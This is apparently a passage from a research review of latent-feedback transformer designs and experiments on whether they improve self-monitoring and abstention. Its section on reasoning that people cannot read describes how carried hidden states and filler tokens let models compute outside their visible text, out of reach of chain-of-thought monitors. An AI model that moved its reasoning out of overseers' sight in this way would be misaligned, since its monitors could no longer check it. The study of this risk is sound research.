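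A signal that forms only in the top third of this network would therefore contribute little to the state passed to the next token. This is the best arrangement for predicting text that was found in training. A model that had to act on its own failed recall might need to draw that state from different layers, depending on where the failure becomes detectable.

### Other designs and what they cost

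In continuous chain of thought, the model writes nothing for a number of steps and instead takes its last layer's hidden state as the next input, as *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) describes for its own version. These "thoughts" must be computed one after another, even during training, and Tang and Lu add that such training needs a long curriculum built from written reasoning. *Rethinking Latent Reasoning for Generative Recommendation* (2026) avoids this sequential computation by putting a fixed set of thought tokens into the prompt. Like filler tokens, these add positions but don't pass deep-layer states back to shallow layers.

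*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the written token and merges it with the previous token's final state. The token's embedding gates the state, setting how much of each number gets through. *Recycler* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) feeds the token and the state into the next step through a small adapter.

| Design | Source | Destination | Training cost | Decoding cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
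| Continuous chain of thought | Last layer | Next input, in place of a token | Thoughts run one after another | One pass per thought |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer | Last layer | Next input, merged with the token | 1.28 to 1.5 times the compute | Under 1% more computation |
| Recycler | Last layer | Next input, merged with the token | Repeated parallel passes | Negligible, according to its developers |
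| Temporal residual | All layers, mainly the middle ones | All layers | About 2.9 times per fine-tuning token | 66 to 86% of normal speed |

ALF adds about 1.1% to the computation for each generated token. Generation needs little extra computation in all the designs that keep the written token, because the model has already computed the deep state.

However, training with only a few passes doesn't match how the model is used. Two passes carry feedback across only one token, but in use it runs across thousands. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on one and two passes became unstable when run with more, and that using three passes for 3% of the training batches fixed this. Cai and colleagues compared eight training recipes and found that the one with the lowest loss was no more accurate in use than a model without feedback. It had learned to work well at exactly two passes, whereas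 generation corresponds to a very large number. A lower loss under parallel passes is therefore weak evidence that a model will be more accurate in use. The evidence for ALF is stronger, because its loss continued to fall slightly with further passes and its advantage also appeared when it generated answers token by token.

### Feedback inside the prompt

Unlike token feedback, latent feedback can also work inside a fixed prompt. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) points out that processing a prompt with feedback takes additional passes, although generating a token takes no more computation than in an ordinary transformer. If the software processes the prompt in a single pass without feedback, feedback begins only after the model has chosen the first token of its reply.

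With a second pass over the prompt, the deep state at "Karpathy" can reach the shallow layers at the next token, and later positions can attend to it from there. How much this helps depends on the task. On tests with short answers, ALF's exact-match accuracy was 37.5% without any feedback, 38.0% with feedback only in the reply, and 39.7% with two passes over the prompt. Most of the gain came from the prompt, although the model without feedback had only one pass over it. Longer answers leave more room for feedback in the reply. A Full-bandwidth Transformer solved 68.1% of school word problems with its feedback switched off, 70.7% with feedback in the reply, and 73.1% with feedback in the prompt too.

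In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang (2026) proposes running the feedback through the prompt token by token, but describes its benefits for reasoning as still "to be established".

An ordinary transformer produces the same hidden states when it reads a text as when it wrote it. With latent feedback, a plain reading leaves out the states that passed from token to token during generation. Wang and colleagues could nearly recover them by having the model read the text three times, after which its most likely next token matched in 99.88% of positions. The text therefore still determines the states, but a model that judges its own draft after a single plain reading has less information than it had while writing.

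### What the experiments measure

These studies mainly report next-token loss, accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests, and state tracking. Several give good evidence that the connection causes the improvement. Cai and colleagues' second stream gained nothing unless it carried its state to the next token, and ALF's advantage disappeared when Xiong and colleagues switched the feedback off. Wang and colleagues also checked that deep information reaches the shallow layers of later tokens. On synthetic sequences, a probe on the last token's shallow layers identified a state set near the beginning much more accurately when the last few tokens received feedback.

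The evidence on calibration, abstention and error detection is indirect. Tang and Lu counted how many of the ten possible final digits of a sum a model excluded, meaning that it gave them a probability below 0.001. Qwen3 1.7B excluded 5.3 digits on average with feedback and 2.5 without. The ordinary Qwen3 8B excluded 4.5, at almost the same accuracy as the smaller model with feedback. Tang and Lu interpret the higher count with feedback as a sign of more efficient internal verification. But the count includes any digit with a low probability, even the right one, so an overconfident model would also score well. A model that had worked out only whether the sum was odd or even could exclude five digits without verifying anything.

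Tang and Lu's other test is more relevant to error correction. They had Llama 3.2 1B write reasoning for mathematics problems, then trained models with and without feedback to give the final answer from the same text. Feedback raised accuracy from 31.0% to 34.0% on one collection of problems, from 36.5% to 37.0% on another and from 2.0% to 4.5% on competition problems. The models may have noticed mistakes in the reasoning, as Tang and Lu suggest, or they may have been better at finishing the calculation. The reasoning also came from a separate model, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model detects errors in its own processing as they occur.

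One of ALF's 17 tests, SQuAD 2.0, involves abstention because it includes reading questions that the passage does not answer. ALF raised the score from 37.5% to 40.1%, while the Full-bandwidth design scored 37.4%. But the overall score does not show how the model handled the unanswerable questions, and ALF also gained two points on the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer.

A direct test would find questions for which a deep layer's state indicates that recall failed, then check whether a model with feedback declines to answer them more often than it does when only that signal is removed. Results from looped models suggest that the feedback connection would not be enough unless training rewarded its use.

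### Reasoning that people cannot read

Token feedback has the advantage over latent feedback that people can read it. If a doubt can reach the shallow layers only as the words "I am not sure of this date", anyone who reads the text can see it too. A vector can carry the same doubt to those layers without it appearing in the text. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own design, which lets a model do more unwritten computation between the steps of its written reasoning.

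Cai and colleagues trained models on reasoning in which filler tokens replaced 25 to 90% of the text, then had them answer after a set number of filler tokens, with no visible reasoning. On school word problems, the model with the temporal residual solved 21% when it answered immediately and 40% after about a thousand filler tokens. Over six sets of problems, it gained ten points on average, while an ordinary model with the same training lost about two. Setting the carried state to zero at the filler positions removed the gain.

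Filler tokens add no depth in an ordinary transformer, but when a deep-layer state is passed from each token to the next, each filler adds a step to one long computation. A reader of the text would see only a row of identical symbols. The experiment used one training run, and models with the usual fine-tuning did not use fillers this way, so the ability has to be trained, either deliberately or by a reward that happens to favour it.

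Some of the reasoning may move out of the text even without such training. On competition mathematics, the model with the temporal residual was right 75.8% of the time, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same data, and its solutions were 9 to 16% shorter. Cai and colleagues think a model that can carry a state has less to write down. The solutions could also be shorter because the model made fewer false starts. But the model did rely on the carried state, because its accuracy on one set of problems fell from 70% to zero without it.

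Researchers could try to read the vectors instead, and Wang and colleagues suggest building monitors from probes, but interpreting such states is uncertain. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that what the hidden states of the looped model Huginn appeared to contain depended strongly on the decoding method. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* trains its model to produce a written chain of thought from its latent one, but a fluent explanation may still omit important parts of the latent reasoning. LIFT's states are easier to inspect because each is a list of candidate words with probabilities, but this format also prevents LIFT from passing on a doubt that has not yet affected its choice of words.

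## Experiments that would support or refute the limitation

To find out whether the lack of a route from deep to shallow layers limits self-monitoring, researchers would have to test separately whether the early decision lacks a usable signal, whether this makes behaviour worse, and whether adding a route improves it again.

### What would count for and against each claim

To test whether a signal such as failed recall is unavailable early, researchers would train probes to detect it at the layer that makes the decision and at deeper layers. The claim would be supported if the deeper probes were clearly more accurate and the gap persisted with more powerful probes, and refuted if accuracy were equal at both depths.

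Even a large gap might hold only for the model tested, because training affects where a signal appears. Massoli and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary models that had as many separate layers as the looped models had layer runs. The ordinary models retrieved facts near the end of the stack, and the looped models retrieved them earlier. Researchers could run a stronger test by training the model to produce the signal at the decision layer and checking whether it still fails.

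Researchers could test whether lacking an early signal of failed recall does harm by adding that signal themselves. Suppose a 60-layer model first registers failed recall at layer 40. They could run each question once, record the signal at layer 40, and add it at layer 5 in a second run. Fewer wrong answers would show that the signal is useful. A third run could add it at layer 45 instead. If it helped just as much there, the model would only be giving the signal too little weight, as with the late refusal signals that Nguyen and colleagues studied. Lateness is the problem only if the signal helps more at layer 5. It would count against the claim if a model trained to respond to the added signal did no better with it at any layer.

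If adding a new route for the late signal improves self-monitoring, blocking only that signal should remove the improvement. If adding the route brings no improvement, that counts against the claim only if training rewarded using the signal and a probe confirmed that the route carried it.

A route may also help by adding computation. Ye and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by testing Qwen3-8B with and without feedback and written reasoning:

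| | Neither | Written reasoning | Feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 44.5% | 44.7% | 49.5% | 49.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.2% | 71.4% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 88.6% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 92.0% |

They conclude that word problems mainly need more computation, while multi-hop questions need access to results the model has already computed. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results for token feedback, which should have helped on multi-hop questions too, because written reasoning puts the bridge entity into the text, where every layer can read it. A bridge entity that became available too late also cannot explain one of their examples, in which a model without feedback wrote down the name of a film's director and then gave that name as its answer, although the question asked where he was born.

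### Controls and the errors they prevent

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Equal compute and parameters | Crediting the route with gains that a larger or longer-trained model would also make |
| A route that carries shuffled or irrelevant states | Mistaking the effect of an extra input for the effect of the signal |
| Layer pairs fixed before the test | Counting lucky hits among many attempts |
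| Comparisons within one question | Mistaking the question's difficulty for information about the model's own processing |
| A baseline that sees only the text | Treating a prediction as self-monitoring when an outsider could make it too |
| Interventions on what a probe reads | Assuming that the model uses everything researchers can decode |

An experiment may need separate baselines to match a looped model's compute and its parameter count. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compares looped models that store 730 million parameters with two ordinary models. One has the same number of parameters and 28 layers, and the other has 112 layers, as many as the looped models run, and 2.9 billion parameters.

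Training with feedback also takes more compute, so a baseline trained on the same text has had less. Wang and colleagues trained one model with feedback on 400 billion tokens, which took about as much compute as ordinary training on 512 billion. After instruction tuning, the model solved 71.0% of school word problems when it used feedback in its replies. Ordinary models trained on 400 billion and one trillion tokens solved 68.4% and 70.1%, so extra compute probably doesn't explain the improvement. On a programming test, however, the feedback model scored 47.2%, between the ordinary models' 44.9% and 50.0%, so an ordinary model trained with equal compute might have done as well.

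The models should also use equal compute when they answer. Ye and colleagues compared their feedback router with LoRA adapters of similar size, trained on the same data. The router scored slightly higher on science questions (55.8% against 55.1%), but the version that achieved this score runs the model twice.

For the shuffled-state control, researchers should train a separate model whose route carries states from other texts. If they only swap the states at test time, the model may fail because it has never encountered mismatched states. That would show that the model depends on the route, but not that the route made it better than an ordinary model. Switching the route off can cause the same problem. Tirosh and colleagues reduced it by replacing the states with a learned vector in parts of the training, so their model also learned to work without them. In a test of self-monitoring, the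 most informative swap would be between questions that are equally familiar but differ in whether the model recalled the answer.

Choosing the layer pairs in advance, on separate questions, avoids the inflated success rates of back-patching, which could try hundreds of pairs per question. But a failure with one arbitrary pair is weak evidence against feedback, because a badly chosen pair can hide a real benefit. When Ye and colleagues selected the pairs in Gemma 3 4B whose states differed most in direction, perplexity rose from 23.8 without feedback to 24.3. Pairs chosen by the trained router lowered it to 20.9.

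*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) observes that most reports of hidden states predicting a model's success do not control for question difficulty. Kirin's study did, by comparing a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. But his probe may have partly detected how soon each attempt stated an answer, so researchers should also match the attempts on that.

This comparison cannot test a signal measured before the reply, because the same prompt gives the same hidden states on every attempt. Researchers can instead compare different models on the same question, as Brzezinka did with familiarity.

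A text-only baseline is stricter if it has also learned how the model usually behaves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's, using the same kind of data for both. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own, so there was no sign that a model's access to its own states helped. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding that predictors of correctness trained on past answers did about as well as model-specific probes.

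*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a less demanding control. It replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were a better guide to its behaviour. But the outside model had not been trained on that behaviour, which alone could make its explanations less useful.

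A probe may find nothing because it is too weak. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) tested whether the way a network weights its earlier layers reveals its uncertainty. Probes on these weights did better than probes on shuffled weights, but no better than a predictor given only the network's output confidence. The researchers then simulated data with a known effect, and the probes recovered only part of it. A null result is therefore weak evidence that a signal is absent, unless the probe can detect a simulated signal of similar strength.

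*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) tests whether a model can control a state that a probe reads. The model repeats a fixed sentence while trying to raise a score computed from its hidden states. An outside observer cannot work out what the score measures, so the model cannot succeed by following cues in the text. The results suggest that earlier evidence of such control may have had more superficial causes.

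### An illustration with twelve layers

A hypothetical experiment shows how a late signal could produce a measurable boundary. A 12-layer model must look up a name from its prompt in one of two learned lists of facts. It has to compute a flag from the rest of the prompt to determine which list to use. Each lookup takes four layers, and computing the flag takes $k$. The lists give different answers and both flag values are equally common, so a model without the flag can be right only half the time.

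| Strategy | Condition | Largest $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the flag, then do one lookup | $k + 4 \le 12$ | 8 |
| Do both lookups in parallel, then choose in one layer | $\max(k, 4) + 1 \le 12$ | 11 |
| Pass the flag to the next token by feedback or in writing, then do one lookup | $k \le 12$ | 12 |
| Use several feedback or written steps | Enough steps for the flag | No fixed limit |

Feedback requires at least one extra token between the prompt and the answer. All versions should receive this token, although it adds no depth in the ordinary model.

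If the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 50% after $k = 8$, the late flag would be hurting performance. The architecture would not be the only cause, since the model could have learned to do both lookups in parallel. If accuracy fell only after $k = 11$, the model would probably have learned to do this, and the late flag would have made it use some width without reducing accuracy. Researchers could then increase the number of lists from two to 64. Carrying 64 candidates is much harder, so accuracy should drop at a value of $k$ closer to 8.

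If accuracy never fell, the model would probably be computing the flag in fewer layers than intended, just as a circuit can merge the moves in an S5 list. To rule this out, researchers should first train models of different depths on the flag alone and on the lookup alone. A gradual decline with no clear boundary might only mean that longer flags are harder to learn. As another check, adding four layers should move the boundaries from 8 and 11 to 12 and 15.

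The best evidence that feedback repairs the limitation would be a feedback model that stayed accurate up to $k = 12$ while the ordinary model and one with shuffled feedback both failed at smaller $k$. If the model with shuffled feedback also stayed accurate, the extra parameters or computation would be the likely cause. If the model with real feedback failed at the same $k$ as the ordinary model, it would not have learned to use the feedback connection.

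Feedback also let Tirosh and colleagues' model solve longer S5 lists, but it did so by extending one long computation. Here, feedback would bring a late result to an earlier decision. Researchers could bring the experiment closer to self-monitoring by making the flag depend on whether the model had retrieved a particular fact.

### Testing abstention in language models

The corresponding test on language models would use questions about familiar people that the model lacks the facts to answer, as in the Karpathy case. Existing models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) likewise leaves it to "controlled training runs" to answer a question about what looped models can hold from one loop to the next.

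Like Xiong and colleagues, researchers could start from one checkpoint and train several versions of the model on the same text in the same order. One version would receive feedback, one would receive shuffled feedback and one would receive none. A fourth, ordinary version would train on enough extra text to match the compute of the feedback model.

All versions would then receive the same training in when to decline to answer. If a right answer scored 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, answering would have a higher expected score than refusing only when the chance of being right exceeded one half.

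A person would count as familiar if the model could state at least two other facts about them. The model would count as lacking the answer if it repeatedly got the question wrong when made to answer. Researchers should keep only questions that fall into the same category for every version, so that differences in knowledge cannot explain the result. They would also have to run feedback through the prompt, or add a few blank tokens before the reply, so that the feedback can affect the first word.

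The measure should not reward a model for declining everything. One suitable score is

$$G = R_{\text{lacking}} - R_{\text{known}}$$

where $R$ is the share of questions about familiar people that the model declines, calculated separately for answers it lacks and answers it knows. Suppose the ordinary model declines 30% of the questions it cannot answer and 10% of those it can. Its score is 20 points. A feedback model that declines 60% and 12% scores 48.

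Detecting small differences would require many questions. Researchers would need about 350 such questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in $R_{\text{lacking}}$ from 30% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need several training runs, since two runs of the same design can differ by chance.

The limitation would gain support if the feedback model scored higher than all three others. Researchers could also check this by replacing the fed-back state with one from a question on which recall had succeeded, which should make the model decline less often. The limitation would lose support if the feedback model scored no higher even though a probe showed that its route carried the signal. If the ordinary model scored as high as its deepest hidden states allow, the missing route would have done no harm in this task.

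### A controlled test in small agents

*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) applied several of these controls to self-monitoring in small agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents, which are not language models, move through a simulated world, collect food and avoid predators. Xie gave them modules that estimated each agent's confidence, predicted its future internal states and produced a sense of elapsed time.

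In one design, the agents received the module outputs as extra inputs and learned to ignore them. Confidence hardly varied, and changing it by hand had almost no effect on which action an agent chose. In the other design, decisions depended directly on the modules. For example, low confidence made the agent explore more, and the agent's predicted future state went into the network that selects actions.

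The table gives the average ratio of food eaten to deaths over 20 training runs in a changing environment.

| Agent | Food per death |
|---|---|
| Modules as optional inputs | 0.90 |
| Modules built into decisions | 1.08 |
| Modules trained on random targets | 0.98 |
| No modules | 1.03 |
| No modules, but a larger network | 1.18 |

Comparing only the first two rows would suggest that self-monitoring helps once decisions depend on it, although even that difference is uncertain ($p = 0.06$). But the agent with built-in modules was not significantly better than one without modules, and the larger network did at least as well, so Xie could not attribute the improvement to self-monitoring. He notes that the study still lacked a control in which random numbers replaced the predictions fed into the action network.

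The result may not carry over to late signals in transformers. Xie says the optional modules failed partly because the agents could already get the same information from their observations. In a language model that lacks a usable early sign of failed recall, feedback would provide new information. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to ignore a self-monitoring signal even when the signal can influence its decisions.
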